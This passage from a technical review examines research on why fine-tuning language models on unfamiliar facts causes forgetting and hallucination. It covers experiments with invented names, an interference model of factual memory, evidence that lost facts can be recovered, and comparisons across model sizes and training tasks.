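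Attention to names alone does not explain the results. On the real questions, accuracy improved with the penalty even though attention to names fell further than without it. When the team applied the penalty to the model trained only on known facts, its accuracy fell by 3.67% and its attention to names by 9.21%. They infer that training on known facts normally increases attention to names and that the penalty prevents this.

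The penalty on changes to attention outputs could also have worked by protecting stored facts. Each attention layer's output depends on all the earlier layers, including the feed-forward layers that may store the facts, so the penalty restrains changes in those layers too.

This evidence seems to contradict the small-model study, which found that attention hardly changed, but the two teams used different reference points. Zucchet and colleagues followed one model as it trained on new people, whereas the Nanjing team compared a model trained on unknown facts with one trained on known facts. If training on known facts increases attention to names, the model trained on unknown facts can show less attention to names than the other without having lost any, which may partly explain the Nanjing result. The models also had different things to learn, since only Qwen had to switch from biographies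 to questions.

### Shared wording spreads the damage

In the last experiment, the team tested what makes the harm spread from one task to another. They rewrote each reasoning task to vary wording and meaning separately. For example, if the training task asks what field Hakam Cheng's major belongs to, a question with similar wording but a different meaning asks for the first letter of that field. A question with different wording but the same meaning asks to which academic discipline "the major pursued by Hakam Cheng" can be assigned. For questions that differ in both, the team used the other reasoning tasks on the same attribute. They measured similarity of wording as the share of a question's tokens that also appear in the training task.

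| Wording | Meaning | Shared tokens | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar | Same | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar | Different | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different | Same | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different | Different | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the meaning while keeping similar wording reduced the loss by only about 2 points, whereas changing the wording while keeping the meaning reduced it by about 12. The team conclude that the damage spreads through shared wording rather than related meaning. However, the "different" meanings are still similar, since every question in the table is about the same attribute of the same person. The experiment shows that a small change in meaning matters less than a large change in wording, but it provides little evidence about questions on unrelated subjects.

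The result offers one explanation for the harm Gekhman and colleagues found on relations outside their training set. All their questions shared an instruction and a short format, which could have spread some of the damage to those relations.

This experiment also bears on whether the model forgets facts or only fails to use them. The model needs the same stored fact to say which discipline Cheng's major belongs to, however the question is worded. If training on unknown people had erased that fact, rewording the question would not have helped, but it removed most of the loss. So in this experiment much of the knowledge was still there, and the model had trouble using it in one particular kind of question. The other eleven tasks and all the plain questions kept training the model on known people, which would have helped preserve the facts. The small model in the other study had no such support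 when it trained only on new people, and its recall failed even in sentences worded in ways it had not seen for those people.

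## The test repeated on open models in 2026, and what it says about the cause

The biography experiments did not settle whether training on new facts leads a model to answer without using what it has stored or corrupts the stored facts. Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt the 2024 Google test on open models, then added an experiment to distinguish between these two explanations and a third, that a network can hold only so many facts. Their paper came out in April 2026 and is in the proceedings of COLM 2026, a conference on language models. Zorik Gekhman, who led the 2024 study, is a co-author, so the repeat was not fully independent.

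### The 2024 test without the middle grades

The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which the Nanjing team had also used. To grade its knowledge, Kaplan and colleagues asked it each question 20 times, with three randomly chosen solved examples before the question each time. They trained it only on the two ends of the SliCK scale, using 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions from EntityQuestions, and measured the damage on held-out HighlyKnown facts. The result is easier to interpret than the 2024 one because the HighlyKnown training questions teach the format without adding new facts, and because an error on a held-out question is a clear loss, since the model had answered it correctly under all 20 prompts.

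The team used only the four relations in which at least 30% of the facts were HighlyKnown: the country a place is in, capitals, the language of a written work, and the country a work comes from. Three of these have countries or languages as answers, which a model can often guess, so the model probably guessed some of the "known" facts.

They compared a run on all 16,000 questions with a run on the 8,000 known ones alone. Accuracy at the end of training was:

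| Fine-tuning set | Known training facts | Unknown training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown | 99.0% | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known only | 99.9% | (none) | 95.8% |

In the mixed run, the model learned the format within one or two epochs, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. In the known-only run, accuracy stayed near 96% throughout. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

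The mixed set was twice as large, so each epoch also had twice as many updates. The extra updates could account for some of the difference, but probably not most of it, because in the experiment with invented place names, described below, training sets of equal size did very different amounts of damage.

### Facts the model knew less well

The team also tracked accuracy on the MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts in the development questions for these four relations. These figures are approximate.

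| Grade | Share of development questions | Accuracy after mixed training | Accuracy after known-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 46.6% | 80% | 95% |
| MaybeKnown | 32.4% | 43% | 60% |
| WeaklyKnown | 5.3% | 14% | 4–5% |

The new facts reduced accuracy most on MaybeKnown facts, where it fell by about 21 points from 64%, compared with about 13 points for HighlyKnown facts.

The last row is odd because training on HighlyKnown facts alone cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 15–17% to 4–5%, while mixed training barely changed it. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on HighlyKnown facts reinforces a way of retrieving facts that works for the most secure ones but makes weaker ones harder to retrieve. The more varied training set may have kept some of the weaker facts retrievable.

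The definition of WeaklyKnown suggests a simpler reason. The model's preferred answer to a WeaklyKnown question is wrong. Training on questions where the preferred answer is always right reinforces the model's first choices, while training on unknown facts can move the right answer to the top by luck. This fits the Google results, in which Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions nearly doubled over 50 epochs when the model trained only on unknown facts, but slipped from 9.0% to 8.5% when it trained only on HighlyKnown ones.

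The sample is small, about 190 questions (5.3% of the 3,530 development questions), so a ten-point gap is about 19 questions. Still, the result means that fine-tuning only on known facts also makes the model worse at recalling facts it barely knew, so the known-only run is not a neutral control for every grade.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Kaplan and colleagues set out three accounts of the main loss.

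Learned guessing is Schulman's and Goldberg's conjecture that fine-tuning teaches a model the habit of giving ungrounded answers. The team reason that, if this is right, any set of unknown facts should do about the same damage, whatever the names in them look like.

According to the limited-storage explanation, new facts push out old ones because a network of a given size can hold only so many. If so, the damage should be spread widely over the old facts and should grow with the number of new ones.

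If the cause is interference between facts about similar subjects, the damage should fall mostly on old facts that resemble the new ones, and new facts that resemble nothing the model already knows should do little harm.

The team acknowledge that the accounts can all be partly true. But the accounts predict different results if an experimenter changes only the names in the new facts.

### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

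The experiment used a single question, "Which country is X located in?", where X was either an invented name that resembled a real place name or a random identifier such as Loc_fcfb46ee. To make the names, the team split real place names into tokens, sorted the tokens by whether they came first, in the middle or last, and recombined them into new names of two or three tokens. For example, the start of Bergamo and the end of Pasadena make Bergadena. The team discarded any name that matched a real place.

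The team paired each string with a real country at random, so the question, the type of answer and the training procedure were the same in both conditions. They ran the test with 1,000 to 1,000,000 new facts. In every run the model learned all the new facts and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly.

Accuracy on held-out real places fell by 0 to 4 points with random identifiers, however many there were. With name-like strings, it fell by several points even in the small sets and by 39 points with a million new facts.

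These results count against the limited-storage explanation. If storage were the limit, a million facts about identifiers should displace as many old facts as a million about invented towns, but the model stored all the identifier facts with little loss of old ones. The results also count against the idea that the model learned to guess indiscriminately, because it had no more grounds for placing Loc_fcfb46ee in Greece than for placing Bergadena there.

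The team also varied the answers in the million-fact runs, using real countries, invented country names or random labels. With name-like subjects the loss was 38, 38 and 41 points respectively, and with identifiers it was 4 points for all three, so the loss depended almost entirely on the type of subject.

In a graded version of the experiment, the team tested whether the degree of resemblance matters. They replaced one or two tokens in each name-like string with tokens typical of identifiers, and trained on 10,000 facts of each type. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how similarly the base model represents these strings and real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They had also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell real cities from things that aren't places, and recorded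 how probable it rated each type of string to be a city.

| Subject | Cosine similarity to real cities | Classifier's probability of "city" | Loss on held-out facts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Name-like string | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

All three measures rise together. The classifier's ranking is less reliable than the other two because it disappeared in one of two smaller reruns, while the cosine ranking held in both. Because the similarities come from the base model, a developer could in principle use them to predict, before fine-tuning, which new facts are likely to do harm.

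Kaplan and colleagues also tracked how far the model's representations of held-out places moved during training. In the first epoch, while the model was learning the format, they moved by about 5% on a cosine measure in both conditions. The shift then stayed at that level when the new subjects were identifiers, but grew to about 11% when the subjects were name-like. The representations also moved relative to one another, which suggests that the new facts disturbed individual entries and did not just shift all of them together. Interference predicts this pattern, but the movement may not have caused the loss of accuracy.

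### A simple memory that forgets in the same way

To explain why similarity should matter, the team modelled the network's factual memory as a single matrix W. Each subject x has a vector k_x, called its key, and each answer y has a vector u_y. The model's score for an answer is

score of y for x = u_yᵀ W k_x

and it gives the answer with the highest score. Storing a fact means adding to W a term that ties the subject's key to the answer's vector. All the facts share the same matrix, so a term added for one subject also affects the scores for any subject with a similar key.

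Suppose that fine-tuning teaches the model that subject j has answer a. To a first approximation, one training step changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

change = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ρ_jh

η is the learning rate, ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The last factor, ρ_jh, is the overlap between the keys of j and h. If the step raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1, and Milan's key overlaps with Bergadena's by 0.7, Greece's score for Milan also rises by 0.7. If the new subject is instead an identifier whose key overlaps with Milan's by 0.05, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.05.

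One such step would not make the model place Milan in Greece. Thousands of new facts, however, push the scores of many countries up and down for Milan, and the model forgets the fact if some country overtakes Italy. The team's formula for the chance of this is

probability of forgetting h ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where g is a function that falls as its input rises. The margin m is the right answer's lead over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, d is the number of dimensions in the vectors, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between h and all the new subjects. The square root is there because the pushes go in different directions and largely cancel. With 100 times as many new facts of the same kind, the typical disturbance is 10 times as large.

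The formula implies that forgetting increases with the number of new facts, their similarity to old ones and the learning rate, and decreases with the margin. The experiment with invented names supports the first two predictions. The margin would explain why models forgot MaybeKnown facts more than HighlyKnown ones, since the right answer presumably has a smaller lead when the model gives it only some of the time.

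Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the formula ranks cases correctly, because it rests on several simplifications. It treats the keys as fixed during fine-tuning, although the team's measurements show that they move. It also assumes that no two new facts share an answer, but in the experiment up to a million invented places shared the world's countries as answers.

If we use the similarities in the table as overlaps, the formula gets even the ordering wrong in one comparison. For a million identifiers, S would be at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like strings it could not exceed 10,000, because no overlap is larger than 1. The identifiers should therefore have done much more harm, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. The formula is right here only if the effective overlap of the identifiers is less than a tenth of that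 of the names. That is possible, because a model's representations of almost any two strings share something that may be unrelated to the facts stored about them. In that case, cosine similarity is only a rough stand-in for the overlap that causes the harm.

### A habit of guessing that applies only to names

The experiment rules out a habit of guessing regardless of what the subject looks like, but a model could learn to guess more selectively. Every identifier begins with "Loc_", so the model can easily learn to treat these strings as a special case without changing how it handles real places. A name like Bergadena has no such marker, so if the model learns to give arbitrary answers about unfamiliar-sounding towns, the habit could easily spread to real ones. It would spread further the more the training strings resembled names. Selective guessing therefore predicts both the main result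 and the graded one as well as interference does.

There is some evidence that models learn selective habits. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, the Nanjing paper, reviews work by Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions in the way that their training examples responded to unfamiliar ones. It also cites Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. But Kang's finding concerns questions that the model can't answer, and the model had located the held-out places correctly under all 20 prompts. A selective habit would have to override secure knowledge to explain the loss. I therefore expect that interference caused more of the loss, but the experiment does not establish this. A cleaner test would mark the invented towns so that the model could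 tell them apart from real ones, for example by putting the same made-up word in front of every invented name. If the damage disappeared even though the rest of each name still resembled real ones, the habit would be the better explanation.

The choice of relation raises a different problem. The team sensibly used only one, to keep the wording and the range of answers the same, but a place's name is an unusually strong clue to its country. A model may place Bergamo in Italy partly because the name sounds Italian. Training on names that contain pieces of real place names but are assigned to random countries teaches the model to ignore that clue. Accuracy on real places could then fall without any damage to what the model has stored about Bergamo in particular. Identifiers would not have this effect, because they contain no pieces of real names.

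This can't be the whole explanation of why new facts do harm, because accuracy on the invented people's majors fell by more than half in the Nanjing experiment, and a person's name gives no clue to their major. But it could have inflated the 39-point loss. It may also have contributed to the losses in the main test and the Google experiment, because unknown places tend to have misleading names. Repeating the experiment with questions about spouses or founders would show how much of the effect depends on clues in names.

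### Interference and the unseen relations

The 2026 test drew its held-out facts from the same relations as the new ones, so it does not directly address the 2024 finding that damage also reached relations outside the training set.

In Kaplan's formula, the key represents only the subject. This works for one relation, but a memory that covers several has to give different answers for a person's birthplace and occupation, so the key must also depend on the question. The keys for similar subjects would then overlap less when the questions were about different relations, but they would still overlap. New facts should therefore harm unseen relations somewhat, but less than the trained ones, as they did in the 2024 test.

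A guessing habit tied partly to the question format is also consistent with the 2024 results. If interference is the cause instead, a model that has learned new facts about obscure record labels should lose more facts about who founded other music companies than about who wrote a particular novel. With a guessing habit, the losses should depend on how weakly the model knew each fact and how much the question sounded like the training questions, not on the subject. Scoring the unseen relations by how closely their subjects resemble the training subjects would distinguish the two explanations.

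### Erased, or only harder to recall

Much of what looks like forgetting is probably a loss of access that researchers can sometimes reverse, but some of it seems to be lasting damage to individual facts, which builds up as training continues.

Kaplan's measure cannot distinguish lost knowledge from poorer recall, and the team say that some of the errors may reflect a failure to recall facts the model still stores. Their memory model also allows for this. When Greece overtakes Italy as the answer for Milan, the matrix still contains the term linking Milan to Italy, but other terms outweigh it.

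Two lines of work show that language models store many facts that they fail to produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues also compared their classifier, trained on the models' internal activity, with the models' own output probabilities, scoring each by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The classifier scored 40% higher on average in relative terms, with a gap of 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. For example, when asked which company makes the Volvo B58 bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The classifier still ranked both correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above every wrong one.

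Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for stored facts without access to the models' internals, so they could include commercial systems such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and having it finish the sentence or answer a question. They tested recall by asking four questions without the article text, two about the subject and two in reverse, each in two wordings. The strongest models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Letting a model reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts it had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those it had not stored.

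These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat. A model passed the storage test if it succeeded at either of two tasks, but it passed the recall test only if it answered all four questions correctly. The surrounding text may also have made it possible to guess some answers, although the researchers tried to exclude such cases.

Calderon and colleagues mention new knowledge in fine-tuning as one possible cause of poor recall, citing Gekhman's and Kaplan's results. But neither their study nor *Inside-Out* compared the same model before and after it learned new facts. The two studies show that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model has lost a fact, but they don't show that fine-tuning made the fact harder to recall.

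A third study, from October 2026, does follow the same facts through fine-tuning. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers for each attribute, such as hometown, in half and gave one half to each group. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

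Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, then partly recovered, and later declined again more slowly. Because group A never reappeared in training, the recovery can only have come from knowledge that survived the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly and steadily without collapsing.

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a memory model similar to Kaplan's. Because all the questions have something in common, their keys share a component. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the early updates all push in the same direction, and through the shared component they shift the answers to every old fact in that direction too. The model then favors the new answers on every question, while the differences between the old facts remain almost intact. Training later reverses the shift because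 of a normalization layer, a standard part of a transformer that rescales its internal vectors. The shift takes up so much of the rescaled vector that it obscures what distinguishes one new fact from another, so training shrinks it once the model has learned those distinctions. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the later decline. When the researchers subtracted the shared part of the change in the model's answer scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

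They then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model pretrained on ordinary text, on facts it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on two kinds of new fact in separate runs, choosing answers that did not overlap with those of the old facts. One kind was about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, and the other was about real products whose manufacturers the model did not know.

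Recall of the old facts fell in both runs. With the invented people it recovered, then declined again later. With the real products it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues think this is because the kind of product is a clue to its maker, as a car's name suggests a carmaker, so the shared shift keeps helping the model with the new facts and training never reverses it.

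To find out whether the old facts were still there, they removed the single largest component of the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both runs, including those the model had kept getting wrong throughout the run on real products. Removing a random component of the same size made no difference. The repaired model lost some of the new facts, but it recalled more old facts than the unrepaired model did at the same accuracy on the new ones.

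This is the most direct evidence that much of the loss is reversible, although it comes from one small pretrained model. It may not apply equally to Kaplan's result, because the facts that Palit and colleagues restored had answers that the new facts never used, whereas most of Kaplan's new and held-out facts had the same kinds of answers, mainly countries and languages. The group B facts in the biography experiment overlapped with the new facts in a similar way, and removing the shared shift barely helped them in the simple memory model. They were lost steadily because the new facts changed the same answers. By that reasoning, a good part of Kaplan's 15-point loss may be lasting damage, and the model is more likely to still hold the facts behind the smaller losses on unseen relations in the 2024 test.

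The Nanjing result suggests the opposite, since rewording a question there removed most of the loss even though the new and old facts drew on the same 50 majors. Both models also trained on many known facts, which may have protected what they had stored, but Kaplan's model saw those facts only in the question format used to test it. Grading the fine-tuned model again with SliCK, under all 20 prompts and with repeated sampling, would take little effort and show how many of the lost facts it can still produce.

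## How far the result carries: other models, sizes and tasks

Most of the experiments so far trained fairly small models on short factual questions, but developers also fine-tune much larger models on very different data. Three more studies used other kinds of training data. *Learning or Self-aligning?* (Ren, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used multiple-choice exams. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used long biographies and general instructions. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal, S and colleagues, 2026) used the documentation of a software library. The table lists them with the earlier experiments and gives model sizes in billions of weights (B).

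| Study | Model | Training task | New facts | What the loss refers to | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | PaLM 2-S | Short questions | Real, unknown to the model | All test questions | Up to 14 points |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Short questions | Real, about obscure subjects | PopQA, compared with training on popular subjects | About 6 points |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Transformer, 0.044B | Biographies | Invented people | Recall of the original people | Near-total collapse |
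| Dang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Short questions | Invented people | Held-out facts about the same attribute | 54% of accuracy |
| Dang and colleagues | Three models, 1B to 32B | Short questions | Invented people | Held-out facts about the same attribute | 50 to 81% of accuracy |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Short questions | Real, unknown to the model | Held-out HighlyKnown facts, compared with known-only training | 18 points |
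| Kaplan and colleagues | Two models, 7B and 8B | Short questions | Real, unknown to the model | Held-out HighlyKnown facts, compared with known-only training | 11 to 12 points |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | General instructions (Alpaca) | Whatever the data contained | Held-out HighlyKnown facts, compared with the peak | 7.4 points |
| Ren and colleagues | Four models, 7B to 70B | Multiple choice | Questions the model got wrong | All test questions, compared with training on questions it got right | 8 to 16 points |
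| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Biographies | Text based on retrieved documents | Share of correct claims, compared with training on its own text | 2.2 points |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | General instructions | Answers written by people | Share of correct claims, compared with training on its own text | 3.8 points |
| Porwal and colleagues | Llama-2-7B chat | Questions about software | Documentation | New material, compared with common knowledge | Weaker on the new material |

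Readers can't rank the studies by the last column because Dang and colleagues report relative losses. The 54% for their 1.5B model means that average accuracy on the affected attribute fell from 54.0% to 24.9%, or 29 percentage points. They give raw accuracies only for that model, so readers can't convert the losses for the other three models to points.

The studies also use different baselines. Kaplan and colleagues compared most of their models with one trained only on known facts, but they measured the Alpaca drop from the highest score any run reached. Lin and colleagues compared training on outside text with training on the model's own text, and both left the model less accurate than the base model.

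The tests differ too. Kaplan's held-out questions are all ones the model had answered correctly under every prompt, whereas PaLM 2-S did not know the answers to a third of Google's test questions, so fine-tuning could not lower its accuracy on those. On a four-option exam, guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right, which limits how far accuracy can fall. In a biography, the score also depends on how many claims the model makes.

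### Larger models

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their main test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. After training on known and unknown facts together, the two models answered 85 to 86% of the held-out HighlyKnown questions correctly, compared with 95 to 97% after training on known facts alone. The gap of 11 to 12 points is about two-thirds as large as for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

On MaybeKnown facts, model size made less difference. Accuracy fell about 18 points for Llama (from about 63% to 45%) and about 19 points for the larger Qwen (from about 68% to 49%), compared with about 21 points for the small model.

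The team's memory formula predicts a smaller loss in larger models, which usually have longer internal vectors. But larger models may store their HighlyKnown facts more firmly, and that alone could shrink the loss. Three models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The repeats in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* point the other way. Dang and colleagues again replaced all the training facts for one attribute with facts about unknown people. The relative losses were:

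| Model | Same attribute | Other three attributes | Separate set of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54% | 3% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74% | 3% | 10% |

The two larger models lost more on the affected attribute, although the team cites earlier work that found that larger models retain facts better. The last column shows no trend, and its values varied so much with the choice of attribute that the differences between models mean little.

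The team trained the 8B and 32B models for one epoch at half the usual learning rate, and the small ones for three epochs. The number of epochs probably doesn't explain the larger models' greater losses. When the team varied the number of epochs for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss on the affected attribute was 52% after one epoch, 54% after three, 53% after five and 49% after twenty. More likely, the larger models lost more because they learn from fewer repetitions. They may have learned the facts about the invented test people better during continued pretraining, which left them more to lose, and also learned more from a single pass over the unknown people.

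The results for different numbers of epochs also qualify Google's finding that the harm comes late. After three epochs, Qwen2.5-1.5B had learned only about half of its unknown training facts, but its accuracy on the affected attribute had already fallen as far as it would. The Google training sets that showed late damage also contained known facts of every kind, whereas here the model had no familiar examples of the affected attribute and so no practice in recalling such facts.

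Fewer facts are therefore new to a larger model, but size does not reliably reduce the damage each new fact does. The strongest models in Calderon and colleagues' test had stored nearly all of its Wikipedia facts, so a training set about well-known people and places would contain little that is new to them. But a company's internal product details are new to a model of any size.

### Multiple-choice exams

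Ren and colleagues, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Meituan, tested the base versions of Llama-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, and of Mistral-7B. They collected exam questions in medicine, history, engineering and law. To find out what a model knew, they asked it each question after a few solved examples and recorded its answer. They then built three training sets of equal size for each model and subject:

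- questions the model had got right, with the right answers
- questions the model had got wrong, with the right answers
- the same questions it had got wrong, with the model's own wrong answers

The researchers added an explanation to each answer and mixed in an equal amount of general instruction data, then trained for three epochs. They tested each model on held-out questions from the same exam, MMLU questions in the same subject, and MMLU questions in other subjects.

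Models trained on questions they had already answered correctly scored higher than models trained on correct answers that were new to them in all 48 comparisons. The average advantage was 11.3 points on the same exam, 14.6 on the same subject and 10.2 on other subjects. (The paper's text gives 14.57 for other subjects, but its detailed scores average 10.2.) This alone is weak evidence that new knowledge does harm, because the questions a model gets right are also easier and less likely to have a faulty answer key.

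The third set deals with that objection because it uses the same questions as the second. Models trained on their own wrong answers still scored 5 to 10 points higher on average than models trained on the right ones. The averages over all subjects and tests were:

| Model | Advantage of known questions over new right answers, in points | Advantage of the model's own wrong answers over new right answers, in points |
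|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 15.6 | 11.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 8.3 |

The 70B model has the smallest gap in the first column, but it is only about a point smaller than the 7B model's. The loss was largest at 13B, so these results don't show a steady decline as models get larger.

The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the harm. In the set of new right answers, the model's preferred option was always wrong. Training on thousands of such questions could teach the model to avoid its first choice, which would sharply lower its scores on questions it knows in any subject. Mistral's results on MMLU history questions fit this explanation. It scored 67.7% after training on known questions, 50.1% after training on its own wrong answers, and 29.4%, close to guessing, after training on new right answers. Training on short open questions could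 have a similar but weaker effect, because the model also has to replace its preferred answer but has no short list of alternatives to switch to.

A second experiment supports Goldberg's distinction between answering from the weights and answering from a text. Ren and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write out the knowledge needed for each question that the model being fine-tuned had got wrong, and added it to the training prompt. Average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 40.7% for Llama-2-7B, from 36.4% to 45.8% for the 13B model and from 37.9% to 41.9% for Mistral. The training answers still contained facts the model lacked, but it could now read them in the prompt. However, GPT-3.5 may have given away the answer, so that the model only had to copy it.

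Ren and colleagues also mixed the new right answers with the model's own wrong ones in different proportions. A mixture usually gave the best results, and the best proportion varied by model and subject. They conclude that training data can agree too closely with the answers a model already gives. That fits Google's finding that MaybeKnown examples were better than HighlyKnown ones. But in this experiment, the data that agreed fully with the model consisted entirely of wrong answers, so its poor results give no reason to add unknown facts to a set of correct, known ones.

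They propose instead that fine-tuning works best when it leaves the model's answers as they were. To test this, they compared how each of 96 fine-tuned models and its base model ranked the answer options. Closer agreement went with higher accuracy for Mistral (partial correlations of about 0.8) and for Llama-2-13B (0.56 to 0.87). For Llama-2-7B, the correlations were only 0.19 to 0.27 and not statistically significant, so they go further than the evidence when they call agreement the "key factor".

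### Long biographies

Lin and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, Carnegie Mellon and Meta, asked whether more accurate training text makes a more accurate model. They had Llama-2-7B write two biographies of each of 500 people, one without documents and one with documents supplied by a search program, a technique known as retrieval augmentation. They then fine-tuned the model on one set of biographies or the other and had it write about 183 different people, without documents.

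FActScore, the automatic method used to score the results, splits a text into small factual claims, checks each against Wikipedia and reports the percentage that are correct. A false claim counts as a hallucination here whether or not the model knew the truth.

| Llama-2-7B | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
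| Base model with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preference training, retrieval-backed preferred to own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The retrieval-backed biographies were much more accurate, yet the model trained on them was less accurate than the one trained on its own biographies. The difference is small (2.2 points, or about two extra wrong claims per biography), and Lin and colleagues give no margin of error. They think the retrieval-backed text contained facts the model did not know, but they did not check this fact by fact. The two sets of biographies may also have differed in style.

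Preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other, had a much larger effect. When the preferred answer was always the retrieval-backed one, FActScore fell to 23.5. Accuracy rose when Lin and colleagues instead ranked the model's own biographies by FActScore, so preference training alone did not cause the drop.

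After SFT on retrieval-backed text, the model made about 37 claims per biography. After preference training on the same source, it made about 48, and fewer of them were correct. It seems to have learned to write in as much detail as someone with documents at hand, without having them. This is probably the closest match in these experiments to Gao's argument about imitating a demonstrator who knows more than the model does.

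Lin and colleagues then ran a more realistic experiment with Llama-2-70B and 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a public collection with answers written by people. They trained one model on the human answers and another on answers that the base model wrote after seeing five examples. For their proposed method, they trained a third model on the base model's answers to instructions that called for facts and on human answers to the rest. They tested the models on the same 183 biographies and on two sets of instructions that require factual answers, 241 from AlpacaEval and 141 from FAVA.

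| Training answers for Llama-2-70B | Biographies | AlpacaEval facts | FAVA | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 50.0% |
| Base model's own | 48.5 | 42.0 | 53.3 | 48.1% |
| Own for factual instructions, human for the rest | 49.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 51.2% |

The first three score columns show FActScores. The win rate is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred a model's answers to those of the model trained on human answers, which scores 50% by definition.

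Avoiding human answers to factual instructions helped by 3 to 5 points on two of the tests and not at all on FAVA. The base model, given five sample biographies in its prompt, scored 53.1 for accuracy on biographies, higher than every fine-tuned model. Part of that gap comes from length, since the base model made about 29 claims per biography and the model trained on human answers made about 48.

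Ordinary preference training lengthened the answers further. The 70B model wrote several answers to each instruction and rated them for helpfulness, so this stage added no outside facts. Afterwards, the model trained on human answers made 35.0 wrong claims per biography, up from 26.8, and its FActScore fell from 44.7 to 42.3. So unfamiliar training facts are only one source of false statements in long answers, and a reward for detail can be another. With a second set of preferences based on factual accuracy, the third model reached a FActScore of 47.9 and still had a win rate of 51.2% against ordinary training. Meta's assistant, Llama-2-Chat 70B, scored 33.2 and made 43.6 wrong claims per biography.

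### Everyday training data

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the effect appears with ordinary instruction data, in which facts are incidental. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. They used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to pick out the examples that contained facts and turn those facts into short questions. They then graded the questions with SliCK, held out 1,000, and used the 229 of those that were HighlyKnown to measure the effect.

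They compared standard fine-tuning with two alternatives. Self-distillation adds a penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier snapshot of the model. Attention-only training updates only the attention layers. The preference score is the share of 200 AlpacaEval instructions on which a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, with ties counting as half.

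| | Preference score | Accuracy on known facts after training | Change from the start | Gap to the highest score in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% | | |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 points | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 points | −1.7 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 points | −0.9 points |

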